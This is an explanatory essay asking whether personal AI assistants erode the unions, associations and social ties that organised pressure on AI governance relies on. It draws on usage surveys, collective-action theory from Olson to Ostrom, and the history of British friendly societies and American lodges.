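# Will personal AI weaken the collective action needed to govern AI?

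## The question and the links in the argument

Collective action is effort by many people, as in a boycott, toward a result they will share, such as a law or a contract. Unions, professional associations, churches and neighbourhood groups have organised much of it, and many of them kept their members by also offering insurance, legal advice, job leads or company. Individuals can now get some of these things from AI systems without joining a group. Several writers have begun to ask whether this will weaken people's ability to act together. The question matters especially for AI, because organised pressure is one way the public can limit what AI companies and governments do with the technology.

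A hospital pharmacy technician might turn to a chatbot three times in one week. On Monday she pastes in a new contract from her employer and asks what the overtime clause means. On Wednesday she asks whether she should retrain as a radiographer. On Friday a supervisor humiliates her in front of patients, and that night she tells the chatbot what happened and gets a kind, sensible reply. Twenty years ago she would probably have taken the contract to a union representative or to whoever had worked longest in the department. She would have asked a friend of a friend who had made the same move about radiography. She would have told colleagues about the supervisor over a drink, and some of them would have had similar stories about him. The chatbot may well give her better answers than any of these people, but it does not introduce her to the colleague who asked it about the same supervisor the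 week before.

Her questions are ordinary. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which covers 1.5 million conversations up to mid-2025, classes 49% of messages as "asking" and puts about 70% of use outside work. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6% of sampled conversations sought advice on what the user should do next in life, and 26% of those concerned jobs and careers. Constance Noonan Hadley and Sarah Wright surveyed 1,545 American knowledge workers who use AI regularly, and 74% had turned to it for some form of personal or social support, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*. Career development was by far the most common form, according to CHRO Association's *Keeping the Human Connection in the Workplace in an AI World*.

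### Terms and the extent of use

Personal AI here means an AI assistant, agent or companion that serves one user's goals. An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Personal empowerment, such as the technician's, is a gain in what one person can do, earn or obtain without other people's help.

A collective good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it. If a union wins a contract that raises everybody's pay by $1,000 a year, and dues cost $600, a worker who pays dues is $400 better off, while one who doesn't is $1,000 better off, provided enough colleagues keep paying. The worker who doesn't pay is a free rider, someone who enjoys a collective good without contributing to it. Every group that pursues collective goods has to find a way to cope with free riders.

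Social capital is the networks, trust and habits of reciprocity that help people cooperate. Countervailing power is the ability of an organised group to limit a stronger actor, as a union limits an employer. The worry about personal AI is that it may empower individuals while social capital and countervailing power shrink, and that this empowerment may contribute to the decline.

Enough people use personal AI for this to matter. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November the head of ChatGPT's consumer product was citing 1.2 billion weekly users, in an interview that ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Among employed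 adults, 38% used them for tasks at work. One adult in ten used them for emotional support, and one in five of those under 30 did, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Roughly three-quarters of American adults over 65 never use a chatbot, so any effect on groups with an older membership should come late.

### Five links

The argument that personal AI weakens the governance of AI runs through five claims, each of which depends on the one before it.

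1. Groups survive partly because they meet their members' private needs.
2. Personal AI meets many of those needs one person at a time.
3. People then join less, keep up fewer acquaintances and get less practice in civic skills, which are abilities used in politics such as running a meeting or persuading strangers.
4. Unions, associations and campaigns lose strength as checks on AI companies and governments.
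5. AI ends up with worse governance than it would otherwise have had.

The claim about why groups survive comes from older social science, mainly the work of the economist Mancur Olson, and it can be tested against history. If private benefits hold a group together, membership should fall when members can get those benefits elsewhere but the group's cause stays the same, as when a government starts to provide insurance that a union used to run. If membership held steady, that would suggest people had joined out of conviction or because their workmates expected it.

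The argument depends on substitution, which here means that people turn to personal AI for needs that a group or another person used to meet. Counts of users cannot show whether this is happening. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, human or digital, and said that transcripts cannot show whom the rest would have asked instead. Some users told Claude that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional, and in those cases the AI may have replaced nobody. Surveys of where people turn first provide better evidence. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a survey of 1,068 Australian employees by ELMO Software, a personnel software vendor, in the first half of 2026. One in seven asked AI for work advice before asking a manager or colleague, 42% went to a person first, and 44% said it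 depended on the task. A chatbot also cannot meet every part of these needs. It can explain an overtime clause to the technician, but only somebody with the standing to bargain can get the clause changed. Evidence that people stop at the chatbot's explanation would support the argument, while evidence that they take it to their union representative would count against it.

The claim about membership, ties and skills has drawn the most confident statements. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a media researcher at the University of Oslo, argues that chatbots reduce people's need for weak ties, the acquaintances and casual contacts who used to supply information and everyday help. Brandtzaeg (2026) warns in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that a population that relies on private agents may gradually stop creating the connections that societies are made of. Fernandez argues that people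 who spend their time chatting with bots are unlikely to develop the civic skills that coordinated action requires. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

A deactivation experiment deals with that problem by having randomly chosen users stop using a technology and measuring what changes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that stopping AI use increased social interaction and reduced loneliness. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. According to the argument, AI removes small exchanges like these, and they had disappeared even though nobody had been using AI for company. This is good evidence about social contact but weaker evidence about joining groups, because talking about a recipe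 is very different from attending a union meeting. A more direct test would give some people or workplaces access to personal AI earlier than others, then count members, attendance at meetings and volunteers for committee work. If early users turned up as often as everyone else, or put the time they saved into their groups, this link in the argument would fail.

The next link in the argument is that checks weaken as groups become thinner. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites a comparison of Tunisia and Egypt after the Arab Spring. Tunisia had an autonomous and powerful labour federation that pushed the new regime toward democracy, while Egypt's rulers had repressed or co-opted such bodies, and its transition failed. The case shows that an organised membership can matter a great deal, but the two countries differ in many ways, and founding a democracy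 is not much like regulating a technology. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests another way checks could weaken: as AI companions make up more of a person's relationships, other people influence that person less, and the social pressure that changes norms may weaken. The most helpful evidence would be a comparison of AI campaigns with large and small memberships. If small, well-funded groups win just as often, a fall in membership matters less than the argument implies.

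The last claim is the hardest to test because it requires a standard for "worse". A modest standard is whether the rules take account of the people AI affects as well as the people who own it, and whether anybody enforces them. If the argument is right, rules should be weaker by this standard where organised pressure is weaker. It would be wrong if governments regulated AI just as firmly without that pressure, for reasons such as national security or expert advice. Organised groups can also push for bad rules. For example, a union that defends its members' jobs may have little interest in whether a model is safe.

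The argument as a whole is less likely to be true than any single claim in it. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. The effect can also shrink at each step. For example, a large change in whom people ask for advice might produce a small change in membership and no visible change in law.

### Ways of acting together on AI

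A fall in membership would matter more for ways of limiting AI that need thousands of committed people than for those that need a handful.

| Form of action | How it can limit AI | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for laws | Legislators set rules on testing, liability or data | Staff and money; a large membership adds votes |
| Collective bargaining | A contract restricts how an employer uses AI | A body that can speak for most of the workforce |
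| Strikes | Lost output makes the employer's plan more expensive | Most of the workforce, and savings to live on |
| Lawsuits | A court awards damages or orders a change | A plaintiff with a legal claim, lawyers and money |
| Ballot measures | Voters approve or block a rule or project directly | Signatures, then a majority on the day |
| Boycotts | The company loses customers or investors | Many participants, who need not belong to anything |
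| Refusal by AI developers' own staff | Staff decline to build or release a system | A few people whom the company cannot easily replace |

Strikes and bargaining need mass membership. In the United States, a union normally has to win majority support in a workplace before the employer must bargain with it, and a strike that half the staff ignore usually fails. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes extending bargaining beyond the workplace to the information that AI companies use, which would also depend on people joining a bargaining body. It argues that without such a body, information either stays under one party's private control or becomes public, where it creates openings for further concentration of power.

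Boycotts and ballot measures need many people for a short time, but they don't need a membership. The New Republic mentions ChatGPT users who deleted the app en masse after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and communities that have slowed or blocked data centres, but adds that local action and consumer choice are not the same as organised political power. A boycott of personal AI has the added difficulty that participants must give up an adviser they have come to rely on. The technician, for example, would immediately lose her help with the contract.

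Lawsuits and staff refusal depend least on membership. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, and that some AI workers are geopolitical actors in their own right. Even if every claim about declining membership were true, a few dozen engineers could still refuse to build something. They would need to trust one another first, so social capital matters here too, though on a much smaller scale.

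### Two neighbouring arguments

Writers often conflate the argument about personal AI with the argument that AI will replace workers and so remove their leverage. The New Republic makes the second argument, saying that companies eliminate roles before the people in them can come to see themselves as a class, and that the displaced workers scatter. Damage Magazine calculates that if AI removed 30% of professional jobs in the United States, and the share of professionals in unions stayed at 14.7%, unions would lose 1.65 million members and union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, would drop from 10% to 8.9%. This calculation holds the unionisation rate among professionals constant, but the argument about personal AI is about changes in that rate. Unions would lose the same number of members even if no jobs were lost, if the rate fell from 14.7% to about 10.3%. Distinguishing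 the two processes requires looking at union membership among people who still have their jobs.

The other related argument is that governments and companies will use AI to repress or deceive. Georgetown Security Studies Review lists five ways in which AI could help authoritarians. One of them, isolation as chatbots replace human company, is also part of the argument about personal AI. The rest are distraction and disinformation, the impoverishment of the middle class, surveillance, and automated violence. These are serious dangers, but they depend on someone misusing AI or on workers losing their jobs. The argument about personal AI would apply even if every worker kept her job and every government obeyed the law, because the harm it describes comes from help that people choose and are right to value. Remedies aimed at abuse, such as limits on surveillance, would therefore not prevent that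 harm.

### Capable individuals as a check

The opposing view is that more capable individuals are themselves a check on power. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* observes that industrial economies kept analysis, software development and coordination inside institutions, so most people had to join an organisation, hire one or raise the money to build one. Agents can give people those capabilities directly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made a similar case for personal superintelligence, and Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* raises the hope that agents could amplify human agency enough to escape old zero-sum conflicts. The underlying liberal argument is that a union that controls its members' insurance, or an employer that is its workers' only source of legal advice, has power over them. People who can get these things for themselves can dissent or leave.

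Individual capability may also make groups easier to form. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) says that widely available agents could strengthen grassroots groups by drafting policy proposals and managing activist campaigns, but could equally amplify the influence of elites. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) considers networks in which people share political messages that AI helps them write and coordinate. It presents the case that these networks resemble a labour union, because they give force to people who hold an opinion but lack the skill to press it, but it says the outcome depends on who governs the coordinating hub. Brandtzaeg raises a related objection to the optimistic view as a whole, that equal access to agents does not give people equal power when a few companies own the infrastructure on which every agent runs.

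The answer depends largely on which burdens of collective action personal AI reduces. It takes less effort to read a bill, write to a legislator, prepare a complaint or find out who else has made one with the help of personal AI. Where that effort kept people from contributing, more of them should now contribute. But the main burdens of striking are lost wages and the risk of dismissal, and a better assistant reduces neither.

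## Theories of why people join and contribute, 1835 to 1995

The French magistrate Alexis de Tocqueville published *Democracy in America* in two volumes, the first in 1835 and the second, which contains the chapters on individualism and associations, in 1840. He argued that equality leaves each citizen weak alone. In an aristocracy, a great landowner could call on tenants and retainers to help him resist a king, but citizens of a democracy have no such followers. Tocqueville thought tyranny would grow along with equality unless citizens learned to join together as they grew individually weaker.

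Tocqueville saw individualism as the obstacle to people acting together. He meant a calm habit of withdrawing into a circle of family and friends and leaving the wider society to look after itself. He thought local self-government kept this habit in check in America. A man who ignores national politics will still turn up when the town proposes a road across his land, and then he has to deal with his neighbours. Tocqueville also saw political associations as free schools where people learned to work together, a skill they then used in business and charity.

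Personal AI makes the pharmacy technician no stronger against a hospital chain or a government. Tocqueville's argument implies that the danger is greatest when people can manage daily life alone, and so stop practising on small matters the habits they would need against a strong opponent. But he does not explain why any particular person would work to keep an association going.

### Whether power creates its own opposition

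By the twentieth century the strong opponent was often a corporation. *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints the chapter of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952) that introduced the term countervailing power. Economists had relied on competition to restrain firms, since a manufacturer who overcharged would lose customers to one who didn't. Competition restrains firms less when a few large ones dominate a market and avoid undercutting one another. Galbraith argued that a firm's workers, suppliers or customers then begin to restrain it instead. They have reason to organise, both to protect themselves from the firm's power and to gain a share of its monopoly profits.

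Galbraith's main example was steel. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked twelve-hour days and seventy-two-hour weeks, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. He credited the industry's own power, rather than the talents of the union's organisers, with creating the steelworkers' union. He contrasted this with farm labour. Most American farmers had little power over their workers and no monopoly profits to share, and no significant farm union emerged. In California, where large farmers did have such power, workers tried persistently to organise.

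The order in which American unions formed fits this theory poorly. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) points out that the first ones appeared in building, printing, shoemaking and other trades with small workplaces, while the vast steel and car factories were among the last to have them. Steelworkers had good reason to organise for decades before they succeeded. Galbraith had explained why people would want an organisation, but not who would pay for it. He granted that skilled crafts were easier to organise, and later admitted that he had carried his idea somewhat to the extreme.

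If Galbraith was right all the same, the growing power of AI companies should produce organised opposition whether or not people have chatbots, mainly among those who have no alternative. He noted that a steel mill's customers could always buy elsewhere, while its workers normally could not move. Somebody who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another, but a clerk whose employer uses AI to monitor her work can't avoid it so easily.

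### Olson's condition for contributing

Olson argued that the theory of countervailing power, like several others, wrongly assumed that members of a group will act together if the group would gain from it. He compared such a group to farmers in a competitive market. They would all like a higher price and could get it if they all produced less, but each is too small to affect the price alone and earns more by producing as much as he can. If the farmers need a lobby to win price supports from the government, each is again better off letting the others pay for it.

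A member of a group gains by paying for a collective good alone if F × G is greater than C, where G is the good's value to the whole group, F is the fraction of that value she receives, and C is the cost of obtaining the good. This means F must be greater than C/G. Olson's illustration was a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. If the rebate would save them $100,000 in total and the campaign would cost $15,000, C/G is 15%. An owner with 20% of the property would save $20,000 and could sensibly pay for the whole campaign. If the property were divided equally among 1,000 owners, each would save $100, and nobody would pay.

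Even the large owner would buy too little. She would stop spending when another dollar would bring her only a dollar of benefit, even though it would bring the group five. The small owners would get their rebates without paying, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the collective good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would gain from doing so, but members can still notice who is shirking, and the group may or may not organise. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. Olson argued that latent groups will not organise voluntarily to obtain a collective good, even if every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

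In Olson's terms, the handful of large AI developers are a privileged or intermediate group, and each has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists without further inducement. The workers and users whom AI affects are a latent group. Olson thought that small groups often defeat much larger ones for this reason, and cited the observation that electricity companies' lobbyists are always at work while consumers' lobbyists are absent. If personal AI removed the special reasons people have for joining large groups, it would make workers and users harder to organize without weakening the developers.

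### Services that pay for politics

Olson explained the existence of large organised groups by selective incentives, which are benefits or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. He thought compulsion was by far the most important selective incentive for national unions. In a closed shop, where the employer hires only union members, a worker who wants the job has to join. Picket lines applied similar pressure during strikes, when anyone who kept working would earn a wage while the strikers earned nothing.

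Some unions also attracted members with services. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members unemployment, sickness and retirement benefits as well as strike pay. In the United States, many insurance companies would not cover railway workers because their accident rates were high, so the railway unions insured them. At first the conductors' union promoted little besides its insurance. When some of these schemes lost money, the unions relied instead on seniority rights, which their contracts guaranteed only to members. Nearly every union also took up members' grievances about overtime, unpleasant work or arbitrary foremen. But Olson found only a few large unions that had supported themselves mainly by such benefits.

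This limits what his theory implies about AI, because a chatbot does not reduce the pressure to join where membership is a condition of the job. The theory predicts the largest losses in groups that people can freely leave and that depend on selling services.

Olson's by-product theory concerns those groups. It holds that a large lobby is funded by an organisation that people join for some other reason. Dues cover both the private benefit and the lobbying, so people will join for the benefit only if it is worth more to them than the full dues. If dues are $50 and an advice service costs $30 per member to run, $20 is left for lobbying, but members must value the advice at more than $50. A rival that offers equally good advice for $30, without a lobby, will take the members away. The organisation therefore needs to offer something that rivals cannot easily sell, such as insurance for people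 whom commercial insurers refuse.

The American Medical Association offered several such benefits. A doctor on trial for malpractice needed colleagues to testify as expert witnesses, and local medical societies supplied them to members. The association's conventions offered technical education. Its journal gave doctors another reason to join and brought in income from drug company advertisements. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received the journal, and fewer than 30% read any medical literature besides it and their state society's journal. University teachers, by contrast, got their journals and conferences from learned societies that were separate from their political association. Olson thought this was probably the main reason professors had far less political power than doctors.

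Personal AI can replace some of these services much better than others. A model can summarise the medical literature, but it cannot testify for a colleague in court or give a conductor seniority. By-product theory therefore predicts that groups selling information will lose members first, while groups whose services depend on legal standing or on other members' cooperation will keep more of theirs.

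Olson also wrote that it would tend to refute his theory if the National Farmers Organization ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives. The group had tried to recruit members without the insurance and other businesses that supported rival farm groups, and its attempts to raise prices by withholding produce had failed. An AI campaign that grew large and lasted for years without offering its members private benefits would be similar evidence against the theory.

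### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a union that 1,000 workers are eligible to join is campaigning for a law worth $500 to each of them. Membership is voluntary and costs $50 a year. One member's dues raise the chance that the law passes by 0.1 percentage points, so her expected gain from paying them is 0.001 × $500, or $0.50. If the union offered nothing else, no purely self-interested worker would join.

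The union also offers advice, training and legal help. Workers differ in how much they would use these services, so the services' value to a worker is spread evenly between $0 and $120 a year. A worker joins if they are worth at least $49.50 to her, since the law supplies the other $0.50. At that threshold, 59% of workers join.

Suppose personal AI now supplies half of what each worker used to get from the services. The services are now worth between $0 and $60, depending on the worker, and a worker still joins only if they are worth at least $49.50. Only 17.5% join, even though the law is worth as much to the workers as before.

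The union can use AI too. If AI lets it answer routine questions more cheaply and cut dues to $20, the threshold for joining drops to $19.50, and 67.5% join.

| | Dues | Highest value of services | Share who join | Dues collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $120 | 59% | about $29,400 |
| AI replaces half the value of services | $50 | $60 | 17.5% | $8,750 |
| AI also lowers dues | $20 | $60 | 67.5% | $13,500 |

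AI reduces membership if it lowers the value of belonging more than the cost, and raises membership if it lowers the cost more. If the value of the union's services halves, the union must cut dues to about $25, roughly half of what they were, to keep its original share of workers.

A union may also regain members and still lose political strength. In the last row, the union has more members than it started with but less than half the income. If the whole saving came from cheaper services, it still has its money for politics. But if it also cut its campaign staff, each member's dues would buy less influence, and the law could become less likely to pass even as membership grew.

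### Conviction, duty and anger

The main objection to Olson is that people also join because of who they are, what they think they owe others, or what has made them angry. The American civil rights, environmental, anti-war and women's movements all sustained large organisations, and it is hard to attribute most of their support to member benefits such as journals and insurance.

Olson anticipated part of this. He argued that respect, friendship and guilt can all act as selective incentives if they distinguish between people who contribute and people who don't. Colleagues can shun a worker who crosses a picket line, and a worker who believes in solidarity will feel ashamed of crossing it. Social pressure works mainly in small groups whose members know one another, so a large organisation can use it only if it is a federation of small groups, like a national union with local branches. As evidence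 that feeling alone is not enough, Olson pointed out that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

He nevertheless declined to explain any of his cases by moral motives. He argued that nobody can prove why a person acted, and that most pressure groups openly seek gains for themselves. He added that if every sacrifice counts as buying a good feeling, the theory could never be proved wrong. He conceded that his theory was of little use for studying philanthropic and religious lobbies, or people who devote themselves to lost causes. This concession matters a great deal for AI, because many people who campaign on it worry more about strangers and future generations than about their own pay.

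One of his replies fails. He claimed that even an unselfish person would not contribute to a large group because her contribution would have no perceptible effect, and he compared her to a man fighting a flood with a pail. But in the invented union, one member's $50 contribution is worth an expected $0.50 to each of 1,000 workers, or $500 in all. A worker who cared about each colleague's gain only a tenth as much as her own would have reason to pay.

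So selective incentives are best seen as one reason for joining among several, and probably the main one for people who care little about the cause. When people belong to a group out of conviction, a better source of advice should not draw them away. AI could still affect such a group by changing how its members feel. The chatbot's kind reply about the supervisor may have calmed the anger that would have led the technician to attend a meeting, or it may equally have made her think she had grounds for a complaint. Theories of incentives cannot show which happens more often.

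### Leaving and complaining

Olson focused on how many people contribute, while the economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), focused on which people leave. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people stay longer and so gives voice a chance to work.

Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the customers with the most reason to complain were businesses with cargo to ship, and they soon switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so managers did not much mind the lost revenue, and the customers who might have made them improve had left. Hirschman thought the same could happen to a public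 school if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private schools.

On this view, a union could suffer badly even if it lost few members to personal AI. The members who find its advice slow and vague are likely to be those who read contracts closely and ask difficult questions. If they are the first to turn to a chatbot, the union loses the people who would have pressed it to do better, including on how the employer uses AI.

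People who cannot leave have more reason to speak up, and Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, found evidence of this among airline passengers. Complaints to major American airlines on Twitter increased when punctuality got worse, especially in markets where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. Tweeting takes almost no effort and requires no organisation, so the result is little guide to strikes or unions. It does suggest that AI's effect on complaints depends on whether it gives people a way out of the problem itself. A chatbot lets the technician avoid a slow advice line but not her employer, so she has as much reason as before to complain about matters such as pay and surveillance.

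### Thresholds and critical mass

Willingness to act also depends on what other people are doing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. One of his examples was strikes, which are riskiest for the first few people who walk out, so teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

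His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first person, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

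In general, the share of people acting at the next step equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the proportion acting now. If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step, and the process continues until the number stops changing. Sudden jumps can occur even in a crowd that is not specially arranged. Granovetter also took a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the spread. As the spread increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

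Personal AI could raise or lower a person's threshold. A teacher who learns from a chatbot that the law protects strikers might be willing to join a strike second rather than third, and in the crowd that stalled, that change alone would get everyone to join. A worker who learns how easily she could find another job might decide that striking isn't worth the trouble. Because small changes in thresholds can have large effects, strikes could become more or less common even if a survey found that AI left average willingness unchanged.

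Ties between people also affect who joins. Granovetter considered someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 people have joined and 52 have not. If she counts everyone equally, she stays out. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of her 20 friends in the crowd have joined, she perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. If she had only four friends there, and three had joined, she would perceive 51 out of 104, or 49%, and stay out.

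Fewer friendships do not always mean less action. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd where everybody had rioted, the cascade usually broke down, and the most common result was a single rioter. In the crowd that had stalled, friendships rarely raised the number of rioters above five or ten. His model supports the narrower claim that people must be able to see what others are doing for action to spread. When employees complain privately to a chatbot, their coworkers cannot see the complaints or respond to them.

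Critical mass theory is about how many people have to act before others find it worthwhile to join. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes how the economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to seminar attendance, pick-up volleyball and political revolutions. He found that the same group can often settle at more than one stable level of participation. If so, a temporary fall in turnout might become permanent, because each absence gives others less reason to come.

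The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver developed the idea in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), which examines how the result changes with each additional contribution. The first few people to report a broken street light achieve nearly everything, and later callers add little, so most residents can safely leave it to others. In a strike, by contrast, the first few strikers achieve almost nothing, and each later one makes the rest more effective. Efforts like strikes therefore need a core of unusually interested or well-resourced people who will contribute early, before their efforts have much effect.

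Marwell and Oliver also disputed Olson's view that large groups are worse at providing for themselves. Campaigning for a law may cost about the same whether it protects thousands of people or millions. Suppose a campaign needs $1 million and one person in 10,000 cares enough to give $1,000. A population of 100,000 contains ten such people, who would raise $10,000, while a population of 10 million contains a thousand, who would raise the full sum. The larger group succeeds because it has more people willing to give that much, provided organisers can find them.

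This makes personal AI look less threatening. An organiser can use it to draft material, keep records and answer volunteers' questions, which reduces the early work the core has to do. Losing many half-interested members would do little damage if the core stayed, but losing the core, or the ties through which organisers find it, would be dangerous.

### Rules and skills

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had solved the free-rider problem for themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined resources that people share and can use up, such as Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. Some communities had managed these for centuries without privatising them or handing them to the state. Ostrom compared these communities with others that had failed, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet.

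The rules make clear who may use the resource and fit local circumstances, and the people subject to them can help change them. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and users have cheap ways to settle disputes. The government accepts the group's right to organise, and in larger systems small groups operate inside bigger ones. Under these conditions people contribute because they can see that others do too, and that cheats will probably be caught.

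A group of freelance translators who agree on a minimum rate for correcting machine translations would face a similar problem, since each could get more work by undercutting the others. AI might help them monitor advertised prices or draft and revise their rules, but it would hurt them if it led them to talk too rarely to know whom they could trust. Ostrom's conditions are much harder to meet for AI as a whole, because its hundreds of millions of users are not a clearly defined group, rarely deal with one another twice and have no say in the rules. Her work gives more reason for hope about a workplace or a profession than about the general public.

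In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady argued that some Americans stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. To be able to take part, people need time, money and civic skills. Verba and his colleagues measured these skills by asking people whether they had recently written a letter, joined in decisions at a meeting, planned or chaired one, or given a speech, at work, in church or in another organisation.

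People often pick up these skills without any political purpose. Somebody who organises a church supper learns to find volunteers and keep to a budget, and can later do the same for a campaign. Jobs provide a lot of practice, but mostly to people who are already educated and well paid, while churches spread it more evenly. American blue-collar workers were more likely to get such practice in church than in a union, largely because many more of them belonged to churches. At the same time, the political scientist Robert Putnam was warning that Americans were withdrawing from many kinds of associations.

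AI can do some tasks that call for civic skills, such as writing to legislators, without the user practicing those skills. Help with these letters should benefit people with little education most. AI is less able to substitute for skill in chairing a tense meeting, because the others in the room have to accept the person doing it. Better letters also don't help people who are never asked to take part. Those requests usually come from friends, colleagues or fellow members, and people who see less of them will presumably get fewer requests.

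### Where the theories disagree

These theories differ most over the importance of members who pay dues for the insurance and never attend meetings. In Olson's theory, large lobbies depend on such members, because their dues pay for work they would not otherwise have supported. For Verba, Schlozman and Brady, they contribute little because they neither learn nor use civic skills, and Marwell and Oliver would expect a determined core to manage without them. If personal AI mainly drives out these members, membership and income will fall while attendance and the supply of volunteers stay much the same. Hirschman's argument suggests the opposite pattern, with the most active members leaving first and meetings becoming quieter well before dues run short. Researchers could distinguish the two patterns using records of attendance, contested elections and committee work, but not using membership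 counts.

As AI companies become more powerful, Galbraith would expect stronger opposition, especially from people who can't easily stop dealing with them. Olson, by contrast, would expect large numbers of people to share a grievance and do nothing, unless an organisation could compel them to join or offer them a benefit that only members receive.

The theories also differ on whether private benefits matter as much as Olson believed. Past cases in which members could get the same benefits elsewhere can help answer this. The clearest comparisons come from insurance, including in countries with the Ghent system, where unions run unemployment insurance.

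## When members could get the benefits elsewhere: mutual aid and unions, 1900 to 2010

In 1904 six million people in Britain belonged to friendly societies, according to Downing's *The Friendly Planet* (2015). These self-governing clubs, which often met in pubs, insured their members against sickness and death. Fraternal lodges did similar work in the United States. Beito's *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State* (2000) gives a conservative estimate that a third of American men belonged to lodges in 1910, and lists hospitals, orphanages, job exchanges and scholarships among the services the lodges ran. Governments, employers and commercial insurers later offered similar protection to non-members, so the societies are an early test of what happens to a group when people can get its benefits elsewhere.

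### British friendly societies and state insurance

Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 made sickness insurance compulsory for manual workers and for other employees earning under £160 a year. The employer bought a sevenpenny stamp each week and deducted fourpence of that from the worker's wage. A man who fell ill received ten shillings a week for 26 weeks and five shillings a week after that. Each worker chose an "approved society" to check his contributions and pay his benefit, and friendly societies could apply to become one. Parliament had extended the friendly societies' main benefit, sick pay, to millions of people, but it used the societies to deliver it.

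According to the Historical Association's *The world in 1913*, Charles Loch, secretary of the Charity Organisation Society, called the National Insurance Act of 1911 the friendly societies' death warrant. By March 1912, 194 societies had announced plans to dissolve, though Hansard (1912) records only nineteen that had done so. Downing studied a sample of branches of the Ancient Order of Foresters, a large friendly society, between 1908 and 1923, and describes the period after the Act as an Indian summer. Branches sold extra voluntary cover to people who had come to them for the state scheme, and their finances improved.

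Commercial insurers set up approved societies too. Beveridge's *Approved Societies*, part of the 1942 report that shaped Britain's post-war welfare state, mentions one with three million members tied to a group of life insurers. Friendly societies encouraged people who had only state insurance to attend lodge meetings and help run the societies, according to a 1929 newspaper article in Papers Past's *Friendly Societies*. The insurers' societies did not give their members this opportunity to take part.

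Participation in lodges had declined well before 1911. Downing used the printed directories of the Oddfellows, the largest of the societies, to show that lodges had been getting bigger and meeting less often since the middle of the nineteenth century. Minute books from five lodges show attendance of 15% or less at most meetings, but four-fifths of those counts come from a single lodge in Conway, Wales, between 1914 and 1934. That lodge grew from 683 to 1,114 members over the period, but never more than a quarter of them came to a meeting that everyone was supposed to attend. It gained members under state insurance, but few of them got any practice in running a meeting.

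Under the National Insurance Act of 1946, the government paid sickness benefit directly from 1948, which left the societies with only their voluntary business. In the traditional account, the societies declined along with the scheme they had administered. Their late success under that scheme suggests that state insurance did them little harm while they delivered it, and that the danger came when it bypassed them. The later decline may also have had other causes. By 1900 almost all the societies had an ageing membership, partly because members tended to recruit people of their own age, and working-class savers were already moving toward commercial insurers and societies without branches.

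### American lodges

The historian David Beito argues that American lodges provided welfare efficiently until regulation and government insurance crowded them out. The timing fits his account for some lodges. *Charity and Friendly Societies* points out that lodges began to cut their welfare services significantly in the late 1930s, soon after Social Security arrived.

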